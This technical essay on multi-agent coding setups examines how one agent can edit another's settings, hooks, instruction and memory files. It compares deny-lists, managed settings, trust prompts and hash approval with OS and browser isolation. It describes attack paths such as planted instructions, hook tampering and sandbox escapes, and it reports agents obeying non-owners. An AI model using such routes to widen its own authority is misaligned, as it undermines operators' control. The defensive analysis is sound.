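Pirch and colleagues argue that designers should treat the model as completely untrusted, just as an operating system has to remain secure when a user makes mistakes. They tested four general-purpose assistants and found that several protections failed even against attackers with modest abilities. They excluded coding agents because those usually run in more tightly controlled environments, so the results don't apply directly to coding agents. Shapira's *Agents of Chaos* describes a two-week exercise in which 20 researchers interacted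 with agents that had email, files and a command line. Some agents complied with people who weren't their owners, and unsafe behaviour spread from one agent to another. The paper reports 11 case studies from this exploratory exercise, which show that these failures can happen but not how often.

Testing also has limits. *SoK* (2025), a review of trust and authorisation in AI agents, proves that no general method can determine whether an arbitrary agent will stay within a fixed set of permissions for every possible input. A particular agent might still be simple enough to verify, but a large language model with access to a command line probably isn't.

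## Can the gap be patched tool by tool?

Makers can also change the code around the model, so they don't have to wait for one that always refuses. A writer-side patch adds agent j's control files to agent i's deny-list, which removes them from W(i). A reader-side patch leaves W(i) unchanged but makes agent j treat its own control files as untrusted when it loads them, so an edit by agent i has no effect until someone approves it.

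### Why deny-lists lag

Writer-side patches are easy to make because Codex and Claude Code already have lists of protected paths, and adding another product's settings folder is a small change. Makers also seem willing to make them, since Claude Code's list covers files belonging to other companies' code editors, package managers and build tools.

Keeping the list complete is much harder because new agents appear and existing ones gain new control files. When Anthropic adds a feature that reads a new file, it can put that file on Claude Code's list in the same release. Makers of other agents may only learn about the file later, perhaps after someone reports a problem, and their users then have to install an update.

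Some control files have no fixed location. Claude Code lets users name a settings file when they start a session, or replace the usual one with a link to a file elsewhere. Anthropic has added both cases to its own protected list because Claude Code can locate the files at runtime. Makers of other tools can't list a file whose location depends on the user. Such files are often outside the workspace, where a sandbox may block writes anyway, but that protection ends if the user gives the agent write access to the folder for another reason.

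Deny-lists usually match names, but the program that loads a file may recognise it by its contents. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reports a case, since fixed, in which path rules missed a version-control repository because its folder didn't have the usual name.

Different products can also share control files and conventions. According to OpenAI's *Hooks* and Google's *Gemini CLI hooks*, both companies' agents provide some variables under Claude Code's names for compatibility. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-48124 Detail* (2026) records that, before version 3.0.0, one code editor could run commands set out in another maker's configuration format without separate approval. A deny-list organised by product would probably have linked that format only to the company that designed it.

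In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set out eight design principles, two of which help explain why such gaps persist. One, fail-safe defaults, is to base access on permission rather than exclusion, which means using an allow-list instead of a deny-list. They argued that designers of a large system will give some objects too little thought, so the default should be refusal. Cohen and colleagues describe a sandbox profile that permitted whatever it didn't forbid as "always one entry short". Omissions from an allow-list are also noticed sooner, because the agent's work stops when it can't reach a file it needs, whereas a control file missing from a deny-list disrupts nothing and can stay hidden until someone exploits it.

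The other principle, complete mediation, requires a check on every access to every object. An agent program can't do this alone. Anthropic says that Claude Code's file rules apply to its built-in tools and to file commands it recognises in the shell, but not to a script that opens files itself. Anthropic advises turning on the sandbox if a block has to cover every program. A longer deny-list is therefore most useful when the operating system enforces it.

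Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings, not absolute rules, and tool makers have a good reason to depart from the first one. A coding agent creates files that nobody could name in advance, so an allow-list of individual files would block ordinary work. Allowing only certain folders, such as the one for source code, is more realistic, but someone has to choose those folders for each project.

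### How much work is the upkeep?

Suppose n makers each keep a list that covers all n products. If every product changes its control files once, each maker must update its list n times, for a total of n² updates, of which only n concern a maker's own product. With reader-side patches, each maker follows only the files its own agent loads, so the same changes require n updates.

| Products | Updates if every writer lists every product | Updates if every reader checks its own files |
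|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 4 |
| 11 | 121 | 11 |
| 30 | 900 | 30 |

Eleven is the number of agents in the source-code study described earlier, and 30 stands in for the dozens that JetBrains editors support.

The n² figure is a worst case. Some products share file formats, so one entry can cover several. Makers could also keep a common register where each reports its own changes and reads everyone else's, which would reduce the work to roughly 2n. But a register would still lag behind new releases, and home-made agents would probably never appear in it.

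Users who write their own rules have a similar problem. Agentic Software Engineering, an online guide, points out that each provider has its own format for hooks. A team that wants the same rule in several agents has to maintain a separate version for each.

### Locks set by whoever runs the machine

The person who runs a machine can keep a shorter list than any tool's maker, because the list only has to cover the agents on that machine. In the earlier example of three agents, each has two peers, so six sets of paths would cover the known control files.

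Codex's permission profiles are one way to set such locks. A profile is a named set of rules on what sandboxed commands may read, write and contact. Each path gets one of three levels (write, read-only or no access), and a rule for a specific path overrides one for a broader path. So an operator can leave the workspace writable but make a peer's settings folder inside it read-only. According to OpenAI, if two rules name the same path, no access overrides write and write overrides read-only, so a second rule that makes the peer's folder writable would undo the lock.

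Suppose agent A is Codex, and its profile makes B's and C's control files read-only. This removes both arrows from A to its peers, so A can no longer edit those files to use B's network access or C's unattended runs. B and C can still change A's files, because the profile limits only A. But the operator has contained one agent with a few lines of configuration, without waiting for any of the tools' makers to act.

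Profiles cover only commands that run in the sandbox. Tool servers and commands approved to run outside it have separate controls. OpenAI advises using exact paths or whole folders for read-only rules, because patterns are less portable on Linux and Windows. That makes it awkward to protect a control file that could appear in any subfolder. Profiles also don't combine with Codex's older sandbox settings. If any file that Codex loads contains the older settings, they replace the profile unless an administrator has set a list of permitted profiles, so an operator should check which system is in force.

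### Settings that agents can't reach

Besides needing less upkeep, reader-side patches work the same way whether a peer agent, a colleague or an attacker made the edit, because they check content when the agent loads it. The maker of agent j also knows what j loads, including any formats borrowed from other products.

An organisation can also keep its most important settings out of the workspace. Claude Code accepts managed settings from several sources, including a system directory and Anthropic's servers. These take priority over user and project settings, except in a few cases where a stricter value from a lower level still counts. Writing to a system directory normally takes administrator rights, so an agent running under an ordinary account can't change the file there. This protects the file from every peer without anyone having to list them. An administrator can also make managed settings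 the only source of permission rules, so that rules a peer adds to a project have no effect.

Codex has an equivalent, described in OpenAI's *Managed configuration*, that lets administrators constrain the approval policy, sandbox mode, hooks and tool servers. If another setting conflicts with a constraint, Codex falls back to a compatible value and notifies the user. Administrators can also list the permission profiles that users may select. This list is a fail-safe default in Saltzer and Schroeder's sense, because Codex refuses any profile not on it, including built-in profiles that OpenAI adds in later versions.

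Managed settings depend on agents not having administrator rights, but many individual developers are their own administrators. The settings also don't reach every session, such as a Claude Code session in Anthropic's cloud, which doesn't read a settings file on the developer's machine. If an organisation delivers settings in several ways, Claude Code by default uses the highest-ranked source and ignores most of the others' contents without warning. A company with agents from four makers also has to write and deliver four policies.

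### Project settings that can only restrict

Projects still need some settings of their own, so tool makers limit what those settings can do. According to Anthropic, as of late 2026, project settings that would start a Claude Code session in auto mode or in the mode that skips permission checks have no effect.

Claude Code's permission rules follow a broader principle. A project's rules that deny an action apply at once, because they can only restrict the agent, while rules that allow one wait until the user trusts the folder. Let A(s) be the actions that source s allows without a prompt, D(s) the actions it denies, and T the set of trusted sources. Leaving aside rules that force a prompt, the pre-approved actions are

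(the union of A(s) over every s in T) minus (the union of D(s) over every s).

Until the project belongs to T, its rules can only shrink this set. Once it does, its allow rules count too, whether the user or a peer wrote them. On a machine with neither managed settings nor a company login, an extension the user has installed can also approve a call that a rule denies.

For many other settings, by contrast, Anthropic's order of precedence ordinarily lets a project's value override the user's own, so the company has to identify each setting that could raise permissions and make an exception for it. These exceptions form another deny-list, but one that is easier to manage because Anthropic controls both the settings and the exceptions.

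### Trust prompts and hashes

A trust prompt asks the user whether to accept a project's settings. Codex loads a project's settings files only after the user agrees, according to OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*. Claude Code's prompt lists the specific allow rules and extra folders the project would add, so the user can review them.

These prompts protect better against a stranger's hostile project than against a peer agent. Claude Code attaches the user's trust to the repository's root folder, not to the contents of its files at the time. If the user trusts the folder on Monday and a peer edits a control file there on Wednesday, the folder is still trusted on Thursday. Saltzer and Schroeder advised scepticism about designs that remember the result of an authority check, because that result can become outdated. Git checks who owns the files before it uses a repository's settings, but a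 check like this wouldn't help either, because all agents under one account write files as the same owner.

A trust prompt can't protect agents that run unattended. Claude Code shows its prompt only in interactive sessions, so agent C, which runs in the build system, would never display it. In non-interactive sessions, Claude Code skips the project's allow rules but still uses some of the project's other content. Anthropic advises users to decide in advance what an unattended run may execute in a repository they didn't write. One option is to ignore the project's settings entirely.

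Approval tied to a hash can catch a change like the one on Wednesday. A hash is a short value calculated from a piece of data, and in practice any edit produces a different value. Codex records the hash of each hook the user approves, and skips a new or changed hook until the user has reviewed it. Gemini CLI treats a project hook as new if its name or command has changed, and warns the user before running it. Neither check depends on who made the edit, and for hook definitions this comes close to complete mediation.

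However, Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) notes that Codex's hash covers a hook's definition but not the scripts or programs it refers to, and that trusting a folder doesn't guarantee its contents are safe. If a maker extended the hash to those files, every routine edit to them would require another review, and the scripts could still load other files. Codex also has an option to skip the review, meant for automated runs where someone has already checked the hooks.

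A digital signature would show who approved a file, so a team could sign a hook once instead of having every member review it. But the signing key would have to be kept where the agents can't use it. If it were in the developer's home directory, an agent with access to that directory could sign its own changes.

Makers can also limit the damage from a harmful hook that someone approves by mistake. Hooks may run with all of the user's rights, as Google warns in the case of Gemini CLI. Cohen and colleagues recommend running such helper programs under the same restrictions as the agent where possible. If B's hooks ran that way, a peer that changed one could use B's permissions but not the account's other permissions.

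### What patches do well

Patches work well against specific faults. Cohen and colleagues listed seven cases in July 2026, and makers had already fixed five of them. In the other two, the maker accepted the report as valid but judged the weakness difficult to exploit. The researchers' company sells a product that monitors what happens to files after an agent writes them, so it has a reason to stress what patches miss and is unlikely to have overstated the number of fixes. CVE-2026-48124 also shows the advantage of fixing the tool that reads a file, because the editor's maker could patch it without any change to the product whose format the editor had adopted.

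Most of these patches take developers little effort. They arrive in ordinary updates and don't require moving a project or learning a new way of working. A hook review interrupts the user only when a hook is new or has changed. A read-only lock on a peer's settings folder is an obstacle only when someone wants one agent to configure another. Updating agents and locking their settings folders is worth doing for a developer who already runs several, even if a more thorough redesign comes later.

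### Why instruction files are harder

Instruction files are much harder to patch. An agent program can ignore a dangerous value in a settings file because the program interprets that value, but the model interprets the prose in an instruction file. As Anthropic's documentation says, instructions don't change what Claude Code allows, but another agent's edit can still change what Claude tries to do with the permissions it already has. If agent B is allowed to use the network without asking, a harmful instruction can cause damage without raising B's permissions.

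In Claude Code's auto mode, such an edit may also influence the reviewing model, because it receives the same project instruction file. The reviewer's judgement is therefore not fully independent of a peer that can edit that file.

A writer-side lock on instruction files would block ordinary work, since about a quarter of the recorded changes in Zarzycki's survey of repositories showed signs of AI tools. Requiring approval whenever a file's hash changes may be practical. Zarzycki's figures imply roughly 18 recorded changes per repository across about 6,000 repositories with instruction files, so a prompt after every change would be a small burden in a typical project. Busy projects would have many more prompts, as would projects where an agent edits a file several times before anyone records a change.

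The review is the weaker point because a harmful instruction can read like sensible project advice, whereas a hook that starts an unfamiliar program looks suspicious. The hash checks in Codex and Gemini CLI cover only hooks.

Saved memory is even harder to protect because agents routinely rewrite it. Claude Code exempts its own memory files from its protected list in ordinary sessions, and requiring approval for each change would bring back the frequent prompts that auto mode and sandboxes were meant to reduce. An agent could instead give memory and instruction files less weight than the user's request, but that would again depend on the model to distinguish between them.

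## How did operating systems and containers separate users who share a machine?

When an agent loads a control file, it usually can't tell whether the user or a peer agent last edited it. Multi-user operating systems have long handled a similar problem by giving each person an identity and recording it on the files that person's programs create.

### Accounts, owners and administrators

Ritchie and Thompson's *The UNIX Time-Sharing System* describes Unix as a general-purpose, multi-user system in which each user has an identification number. When a user runs a program that creates a file, the system stores that user's number as the file's owner, and the owner decides who else may read or change the file. The kernel, the core of the operating system, checks these permissions whenever a program opens a file, regardless of what the file is for.

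Settings for the whole machine belong to an administrator account. Ordinary users can generally read them but not change them, so one user can't alter what everyone else's programs load.

Suppose Ann and Ben have separate accounts on one machine. Ann's programs can't change Ben's settings unless Ben's permissions allow it, and neither user needs a list of the files the other's programs load. If Ben installs a new program, its settings will belong to him and have the same protection, whereas a deny-list would need a new entry.

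File permissions separate users only if the permissions are set sensibly. Early Unix commands made nearly every new file readable and writable by everyone. File permissions also don't separate programs that one person runs, such as several agents under one developer's account.

### Git's ownership check

The closest precedent for agents loading each other's control files is a flaw in Git, the version-control program, that its developers fixed in April 2022. On a machine with several users, Git could load settings that another user had left in a shared folder, and some settings can make it run other programs. Schindelin (2022), in *fix-CVE-2022-24765.patch*, gives the example of university computer rooms, where any user can create folders on a shared disk. The victim didn't have to run Git deliberately, because many other tools run it in the background, according to GitHub's *Git security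 vulnerability announced* (2022).

Git normally looks for a repository in the current folder and then in the folders above it. Since version 2.35.2, it has stopped at any folder owned by a different user. By default, it doesn't read settings or run hooks from another user's repository. Users can list exceptions, but Git reads that list only from configuration that a repository can't change, so a hostile project can't exempt itself. The first version of the check didn't check who owned the folder where a repository keeps its data, according to a later change to Git's *setup* code.

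This reader-side patch protects users from anyone with a different account, whatever program that person used. But it can't separate agents that share an account, because every file they write has the same owner.

Git developers discussed this limit on their mailing list in the same month. Maitin-Shepard (2022), in *Limitations of ownership checking fox for CVE-2022-24765*, argued that owning a file doesn't make it trustworthy, since the user may have unpacked it from a stranger's archive. Ævar Arnfjörð Bjarmason replied that such cases were outside the scope of the fix, but agreed that Git was "on the wrong path" in considering ownership at all. Both preferred a list of approved settings or repositories, like the one in the text editor Emacs.

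Bjarmason also objected that the check was all-or-nothing. People who exempt a shared repository so they can keep using it also accept any setting that someone adds later. Trusting a whole folder in Claude Code has the same weakness. Bjarmason would have blocked only the dangerous settings. Maitin-Shepard answered that this wouldn't cover dangerous settings that Git's developers might add in future, which is the usual problem with deny-lists.

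### Rules for programs instead of people

A file's owner sets its ordinary permissions and can change them, so security engineers call these permissions discretionary. Mandatory access control adds rules that the owner can't override. Red Hat's *Security and SELinux* describes one such system, SELinux, which puts extra labels on every file and requires both users and programs to have the right access for each label. SELinux is on by default in Red Hat's main version of Linux. An alternative, AppArmor, attaches its rules to programs "rather than to users", according to Debian's *AppArmor* manual.

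With rules like these, the kernel can treat two programs differently even if the same person started both. An administrator could write a profile that lets agent A edit source code but not agent B's control files, and A could not change the profile from an ordinary account. The profile would also have to cover the programs that A starts, such as a shell.

However, according to the Linux kernel's *AppArmor* documentation, a program without a profile runs unconfined, restricted only by the ordinary permissions. A newly installed agent, or a home-made script that counts as one, would therefore have the account's full access until someone wrote a profile for it. The administrator would also have to know which workspace files are control files, as the author of a deny-list does.

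### Windows integrity levels

Microsoft took a simpler approach in Windows Vista. Microsoft's *What is the Windows Integrity Mechanism?* gives its purpose as restricting less trustworthy programs that run under the same user account. Windows gives programs and files one of four main levels: low, medium, high or system. By default, a program can write to a file only if

level(program) ≥ level(file),

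and only if the ordinary permissions allow it too. A standard user's programs run at medium. Internet Explorer's protected mode ran the browser at low, so that code from a web page would have trouble changing the user's files.

According to Microsoft's *Mandatory Integrity Control*, Windows treats any file without a label as medium integrity, so a low-integrity program can't change an unlabeled settings file. This is what Saltzer and Schroeder call a fail-safe default, and it doesn't require SELinux's labels or AppArmor's profiles.

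The rule is close to Biba's ring policy because it limits writing but not reading. Windows programs constantly share information, for instance through copy and paste, so Microsoft didn't adopt Biba's strict rule, which would have broken many of them.

A developer could in principle run every agent at low integrity and keep all control files at medium. The project's source files would also have to be low so that the agents could edit them. Any file an agent created would be low too, including a new control file. Another agent could still load that file, because Windows doesn't stop programs from reading lower-level files, so agent programs would have to check the label and ignore control files marked low. Unlike Git's check, this one could distinguish an agent's work from the user's if the user's own programs ran at medium.

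Without such an arrangement, integrity levels do little to separate programs running at the same level. Microsoft's *Windows Integrity Mechanism Design* says that programs at the medium level face no restrictions in how they interact with each other or with medium data. Putting the agents on different levels would protect only the higher agent's files from the other agent. If A ran at low and B at medium, A couldn't write to B's medium files, but B could still write to A's.

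Microsoft's *How the Integrity Mechanism Is Implemented in Windows Vista* explains that when an administrator runs some programs at medium integrity and others at high integrity, both groups use and can change the same personal settings. Microsoft accepted this for compatibility with existing applications. A high-integrity program could therefore load settings that a medium-integrity one had changed, much as one agent can load a peer's edits.

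### Android gives every app its own identity

Android uses the Unix mechanism for separating users to separate apps. Each app gets its own user ID and a private folder, and the kernel keeps other apps out of that folder just as it would keep one user out of another's.

*The Android Platform Security Model* (Mayrhofer, Vander Stoep and colleagues, 2019) explains that a malicious program on a desktop computer often doesn't need to break through any security boundary, because the user's own permissions are enough to do the damage. Ransomware, for example, can encrypt all of a user's files with only those permissions. Android therefore doesn't treat an app as fully authorised to act for the person using it. This addresses the problem of several programs working for one person more directly than giving each person a separate account does.

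The identity also helps when apps communicate. *Android Security Framework* (2014), a study of access control on Android, describes how the system identifies the calling app to a system service, which checks that app's permissions before it responds. Many local services on a developer's machine have no comparable check.

Apps can still share data, but several parties have to agree. For one app to send a photo to another, the first app has to offer it, the user has to choose the second app, and the second app has to accept. Through this exchange, Android gives the second app access only to that photo.

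Separate user numbers did not fully isolate Android apps from each other, and Android's developers spent years closing the remaining gaps. An app could still make its own files accessible to every other app, which Android's *Application Sandbox* says led to data leaks and confused deputy vulnerabilities. Android 9 blocked this for newer apps by giving each one a separate SELinux sandbox. Android 10 then restricted each app's access to shared storage, largely to its own folder and the media files it had created.

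A developer could copy the basic idea by giving each agent its own account on an ordinary computer. Each agent's personal control files and saved credentials would then be in a home directory that the other agents couldn't write to. Four agents would need four accounts, with no need to maintain 16 sets of paths.

The project folder is hard to separate because coding agents have to edit the same source code, whereas most phone apps can keep their working files private. The developer could let all the agents' accounts write to the source folders while keeping ownership of the control files. On Unix, though, permission to write in a folder normally includes permission to delete and replace the files in it. Making a control file read-only therefore protects it only if the agents also can't write to its folder, but some control files have to sit in the project's main folder.

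Separate accounts also lose the convenience of the developer's existing tools and logins. Git's ownership check would get in the way, since most of the agents would be opening a repository owned by another user. *CVE-2022-24765 and safe.directory settings* is a user's complaint that the check would break containers and deployment scripts for this reason. The developer would have to add an exception for each agent, which would turn off Git's protection for that repository.

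### Containers that share a folder

A container runs a program with its own view of the system while sharing the machine's kernel with everything else. Linux creates this view with namespaces. According to Pirch and colleagues, namespaces can give a group of programs its own process numbers, network, attached file systems, user numbers, machine name and communication channels between programs. A program in one container normally can't see or interfere with the programs in another.

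Containers often need to share files, so an operator can attach the same folder, or volume, to more than one of them. The namespace determines whether a container can see the folder. It doesn't record which container wrote a file there or hide one container's changes from another.

Kubernetes uses this arrangement in its basic unit, the pod, which the documentation page *Pods* defines as one or more containers with shared storage and network resources. In one example, a web server in one container publishes the files in a shared volume, while a second container updates those files from a remote source. The second container therefore controls what the server sends to visitors without touching the server's process. This is intentional, and Kubernetes recommends sharing a pod only for containers that work closely together.

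Suppose the developer in the earlier example puts agents A and B in separate containers and attaches the same writable project folder to both. A can no longer reach B's process, home directory or saved credentials. But A can still edit any of B's control files in the project, and B will load the edited version at the start of its next session. The arrow from A to B in the influence graph remains, though fewer files now create it. Attaching B's control files to A's container as read-only would remove them from the graph, but would require another list of paths.

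Containers in one pod also share a network address and can reach each other's local services. If A and B were in the same pod, a service that accepted every local connection would accept connections from both agents.

Some containers also have access to a control socket, through which programs send commands to a service that manages the machine. Docker, a popular container system, has a background service that starts containers on request. The new container's programs belong to Docker's service and not to the agent that asked for them, so a monitor that follows only the agent's own programs would miss them. Pirch and colleagues had to allow for this when they monitored agents. Limits on the agent can also fail to cover these programs. An agent that can send commands to such a service can use its authority, and the service may become a confused deputy.

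### What current agents have adopted

Pirch and colleagues compared agents with operating systems to see which of these protections agents already have. In their comparison, the model is an untrusted user, the agent program is the kernel, and tools are the requests that a user's programs make to the kernel. They looked for nine kinds of protection in four open-source assistants, each the most popular project of its type. OpenClaw has the broadest range of features, IronClaw emphasises security, Nanobot keeps its code small, and NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside a container.

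The researchers ran each assistant in a virtual machine, which they reset before every test, and recorded what happened with a monitor in the kernel. They tried 16 attacks and counted one as successful if it worked within three attempts. All 16 succeeded against OpenClaw, which has no sandbox by default. Between 7 and 11 succeeded against each of the others, although some attacks didn't apply to every assistant.

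Against the three assistants with sandboxes, attacks that a sandbox should stop, such as changing the assistant's own code or collecting credentials, succeeded in only two of 15 cases. Attacks that crossed from one user or add-on to another inside the same assistant succeeded in 11 of the 13 cases where they applied. The researchers found no deliberate attempt in any of the four assistants to isolate tasks from each other. A sandbox around the whole assistant protected the machine fairly well but gave little protection to the users and add-ons sharing it. Agents from different makers in one container could have a similar problem, though the study didn't test that.

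The researchers conclude that the choice of model has a negligible effect on many of the attacks. This fits the IronClaw results, where seven attacks succeeded with the original model and six with the more capable GPT-5.5, but with OpenClaw the number fell from 16 to five. The researchers hadn't adapted the attacks to the new model, so a determined attacker might do better. Still, the model clearly mattered more with OpenClaw, where the surrounding code enforced less.

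Some assistants already protect their control files with operating-system methods. NemoClaw builds its configuration into the container and prevents the agent from changing it. Others apply such methods to only part of the system. IronClaw, for instance, runs tools in a restricted environment when it calls them directly, but not when it reaches them through an MCP server. Pirch and colleagues argue that combining the protections found across the four assistants would improve security without new research. That seems right for sandboxes and network limits, but it wouldn't isolate tasks from each other, because none of the four does that.

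### What would carry over to agents

| Mechanism | What it separates | What an agent equivalent would need | What does not carry over |
|---|---|---|---|
| User accounts and file ownership | People who share a machine | An account for each agent, and control files that no agent owns | People can mostly keep to their own files, but agents edit the same project |
| Git's ownership check | A user's settings from other users' settings | A reliable record of which agent wrote each control file | Under one account, every file has the same owner |
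| SELinux and AppArmor | Programs, even under one account | Rules for each agent and for the programs it starts | Under AppArmor, a new or home-made agent has no profile and runs unconfined |
| Windows integrity levels | Less trusted programs from more trusted files | All agents below all control files, and agent programs that ignore control files with a low label | Agents at the same level can still change each other's files |
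| Android app identities | Apps that work for one person | A private folder for each agent and a controlled way to share files | Most apps don't need a common folder that all of them can edit |
| Container namespaces | Processes, networks and files that containers don't share | A container for each agent, with peers' control files read-only and no access to control sockets | A writable project folder connects the agents again |

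## What do browser extensions show about many tools inside one program?

A browser extension is a small program, usually from an outside developer, that adds features to a web browser. Someone who installs five is in much the same position as a developer with several agents, because the programs come from makers who don't coordinate, work for one person, and run inside one host. Firefox originally did little to separate its extensions. Google designed Chrome's extensions to be more isolated, and Firefox moved to a similar model in 2017, so there is some evidence of separation's benefits and drawbacks.

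### Old Firefox extensions

Firefox's older extensions ran with the user's full rights, so they could read and write any of the user's files or start other programs. *Protecting Browsers from Extension Vulnerabilities* (Barth, Saxena and Boodman, 2010) analysed 25 popular Firefox extensions and found that 88% didn't need full rights.

The extensions also shared one namespace, so any function or variable that one extension defined globally was available to all the others. An extension could call or replace another extension's functions and change its stored values. Firefox's developers had long known about this, but they treated it as a source of accidental errors when two extensions chose the same name for a function or variable.

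Buyukkayhan, Onarlioglu and colleagues (2016), in *CrossFire*, showed that it was a security problem too. A malicious extension didn't have to contain any suspicious code, because it could use a legitimate extension as a confused deputy. If C(e) is the set of powers that extension e exposes to the others, then a malicious extension could draw on

the union of C(e) over every installed extension e.

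This resembles the formula for an agent's effective authority in the influence graph. The researchers built a program to search for such exposed powers and checked many of its findings by hand:

| Extensions | Number examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The ten most popular | 10 | 9 had flaws that the researchers could exploit |
| Random sample of the top 2,000 | 323 | 351 suspected flaws, of which 255 were real |
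| The whole top 2,000 | 2,000 | 4,462 suspected flaws, with an estimated 3,018 or more real |
| Extensions built with a newer, more isolated kit | 1,028 | 8 real flaws, in 5 extensions |

The 255 real flaws make up 73% of the suspected flaws in the sample, not 73% of the extensions. At least half of the top 2,000 extensions had no suspected flaws, while one had 238. Of the real flaws, 169 gave access to the network and 40 to files.

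Mozilla, which makes Firefox, reviewed extensions before listing them. To test the review, the researchers submitted a harmless extension that quietly used a function of a popular one. It passed Mozilla's strictest review, in which people read the code, and drew no security warning. One trial can't show how often reviewers would miss such an extension, but their task was difficult because they would have had to consider it in combination with every other extension a user might have.

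Buyukkayhan and colleagues concluded that the strongest remedy was to isolate each extension's scripts from the others. They didn't know how burdensome this would be, or whether any extension legitimately relied on the shared namespace. As a weaker alternative, they suggested giving reviewers tools that detect when one extension uses another.

The last row of the table suggests that isolation works, since only 0.5% of the extensions built with the newer kit had flaws. But the comparison isn't controlled, because developers may have chosen the kit mainly for simpler extensions. Mozilla had made the kit optional and left some features out of it, and in October 2014 only 12% of the top 2,000 extensions used it.

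### How Chrome separated extensions

Google adopted the design by Barth and colleagues for Chrome. Each extension must declare the permissions it needs, such as access to bookmarks or particular websites, and Chrome blocks it from anything else. Chrome also splits each extension into content scripts, which work on web pages and have almost no other powers, and a core, which holds the extension's permissions and doesn't touch web pages directly. The two communicate by sending messages.

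The third part of the design, called isolated worlds, gives each script its own variables and functions. Boodman (2010) explains in *Academic paper on Chromium extensions* that scripts can all change a web page and see each other's changes, but can't exchange references to each other's objects. This prevents one program's powers from leaking to another by accident. *Content scripts*, Google's current documentation, says that extensions are isolated from each other as well as from the page.

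The web page therefore plays a role similar to that of the project folder. Chrome separated the programs but still let them work on the same page, because many extensions exist to change web pages.

In *An Evaluation of the Google Chrome Extension Security Architecture*, Carlini, Felt and Wagner (2012) reviewed the 50 most popular extensions and 50 random ones to test how well this worked. They found 70 flaws in 40 of them. Isolated worlds were the most effective defense, as only three extensions had flaws in their content scripts. Twenty-seven extensions, including some of those three, had flawed cores. Without Chrome's permission system, each flawed core would have given an attacker all of the browser's powers. With permissions, 12 of the 27 exposed every website the user visited, and the rest exposed less.

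The split into components was less reliable because each developer decided which messages the core would act on. In 23 of the 61 extensions with sound content scripts, a compromised script could have used some or all of the core's permissions. The split would have fully protected the other 38 (62%).

The study also illustrates the difference between asking many developers to fix their extensions and changing the platform. Carlini and colleagues contacted 32 developers about flaws. By February 2012, 19 had fixed them and seven had acknowledged but not completely fixed them. Several developers had meanwhile introduced new flaws. The researchers calculated that banning two unsafe coding practices in Chrome extensions would prevent 47 of the 50 most severe flaws. One of the bans would have broken 79% of the extensions, although their developers could have adapted them without major changes. Partly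 because of the study, Google required extensions that used new features to follow a related set of restrictions.

However, the researchers assumed that extension developers were honest. They studied attacks from websites and networks, so their results are only indirect evidence about attacks between extensions. Heule (2015) criticises Chrome's design for relying on the same assumption, because a malicious extension could still easily leak sensitive data from the web pages it could access.

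### What Firefox's change cost

In August 2015 Mozilla announced that Firefox would replace its old extension model with WebExtensions, a model largely compatible with Chrome's. Security was only one of the reasons. According to Mozilla's *The Future of Developing Firefox Add-ons* (2015), the old extensions had "complete access to Firefox's internal implementation", so changes to the browser kept breaking them. Mozilla wanted to divide Firefox into several processes, which would break many more. Mozilla's *WebExtensions* lists six goals, of which one concerns security and privacy and the others are mostly about compatibility and easier development and review.

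The switch came with Firefox 57 in November 2017, 27 months after the announcement. Mozilla had expected it to take 12 to 18 months.

Mozilla admitted in the announcement that many existing extensions couldn't yet be rebuilt with the new tools, and promised to add features for the most popular ones. It didn't estimate how many extensions would disappear. Extensions that nobody maintained were especially at risk. gHacks' *The next 12 months will change Firefox's add-on landscape fundamentally* made this point about the move to several processes. The announcement drew 471 comments, some from users who said they would stay on an old version or change browsers. One comment on Palant's *Missing a rationale for WebExtensions* (2015) called the range of extensions Firefox's one key benefit.

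Extensions probably lost most of these abilities because they had less access to the browser, not because they were separated from each other. An extension that redesigned Firefox's menus needed access to the menus but seldom needed another extension's variables, so separation alone may have removed few abilities.

### Code editors kept the older arrangement

Extensions for code editors are closer to the old Firefox model. Microsoft's *Extension runtime security* explains that a Visual Studio Code (VS Code) extension can do anything the editor can, including running programs and changing workspace settings. An older copy of Microsoft's *Extending Visual Studio Code* describes one process shared by all extensions. Microsoft's current documentation, *Extension Host*, describes several, but VS Code assigns extensions to them mainly by where they run, such as on the user's machine or a remote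 one. The stated purpose is to stop a badly behaved extension from slowing the editor down, not to protect extensions from each other.

In *Protect Your Secrets*, Liu, Tantithamthavorn and Li (2024) used an automated tool to check 27,261 extensions and found that 2,325 (8.5%) exposed passwords, keys or similar data to other extensions. They describe each extension as having its own process, which conflicts with Microsoft's account. Their main finding doesn't depend on this, because extensions in separate processes can still share settings and files.

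*UntrustIDE* (Lin, Koishybayev and colleagues, 2024) reports far fewer flaws. They studied 25,402 extensions and confirmed that an attacker could run code through 21 of them, which together had more than six million installations. The studies' results differ mostly because they counted different things. Lin and colleagues assumed that no extension was malicious, looked for attacks from outside, and counted only flaws they had demonstrated. The most common source of these flaws was workspace settings and files, which a peer agent can often edit.

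It is questionable to assume that extensions are honest. *Developers Are Victims Too* (2024) found suspicious behaviour in 5.6% of the extensions it examined, though such behaviour isn't always malicious. Microsoft scans extensions for malware, tests them in an isolated machine and removes those it finds malicious. Since early 2025, VS Code has also asked users whether they trust a new publisher. These measures help keep bad extensions out, but they don't limit what an installed extension can reach.

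### What workspace trust separates

VS Code has a boundary around projects. According to Microsoft's *Workspace Trust*, a new folder opens in Restricted Mode, which disables agents, the terminal, automated tasks and some of the project's settings. It also disables or limits extensions, unless their developers have declared them safe to run there. The user can read and edit the code before deciding whether to trust the folder.

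Workspace Trust in VS Code separates an unfamiliar project from the user's tools. Like trust in Claude Code, it applies to the whole folder, so it doesn't separate the tools from each other. If the user trusts a parent folder, all the projects inside it become trusted too. Microsoft also warns that a malicious extension can ignore Restricted Mode, which VS Code uses for untrusted folders.

Other editors have similar features with different rules. The restricted mode in Zed's *Worktree trust* blocks a project's settings and tasks. If an extension's developer has declared nothing about trust, VS Code disables the extension in an untrusted folder, but Theia, an editor that can run VS Code extensions, loads it. A user who opens an untrusted project in both editors therefore gets different protection from that extension.

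### An editor that hosts rival agents

VS Code has started to take on some of a platform owner's role for agents. Microsoft's *Agent Host architecture* describes one process that can run Copilot, Claude and Codex and manage their sessions. The process uses an open protocol to keep a session synchronised across several windows or devices, and GitHub (2026) reported further work on that protocol in June.

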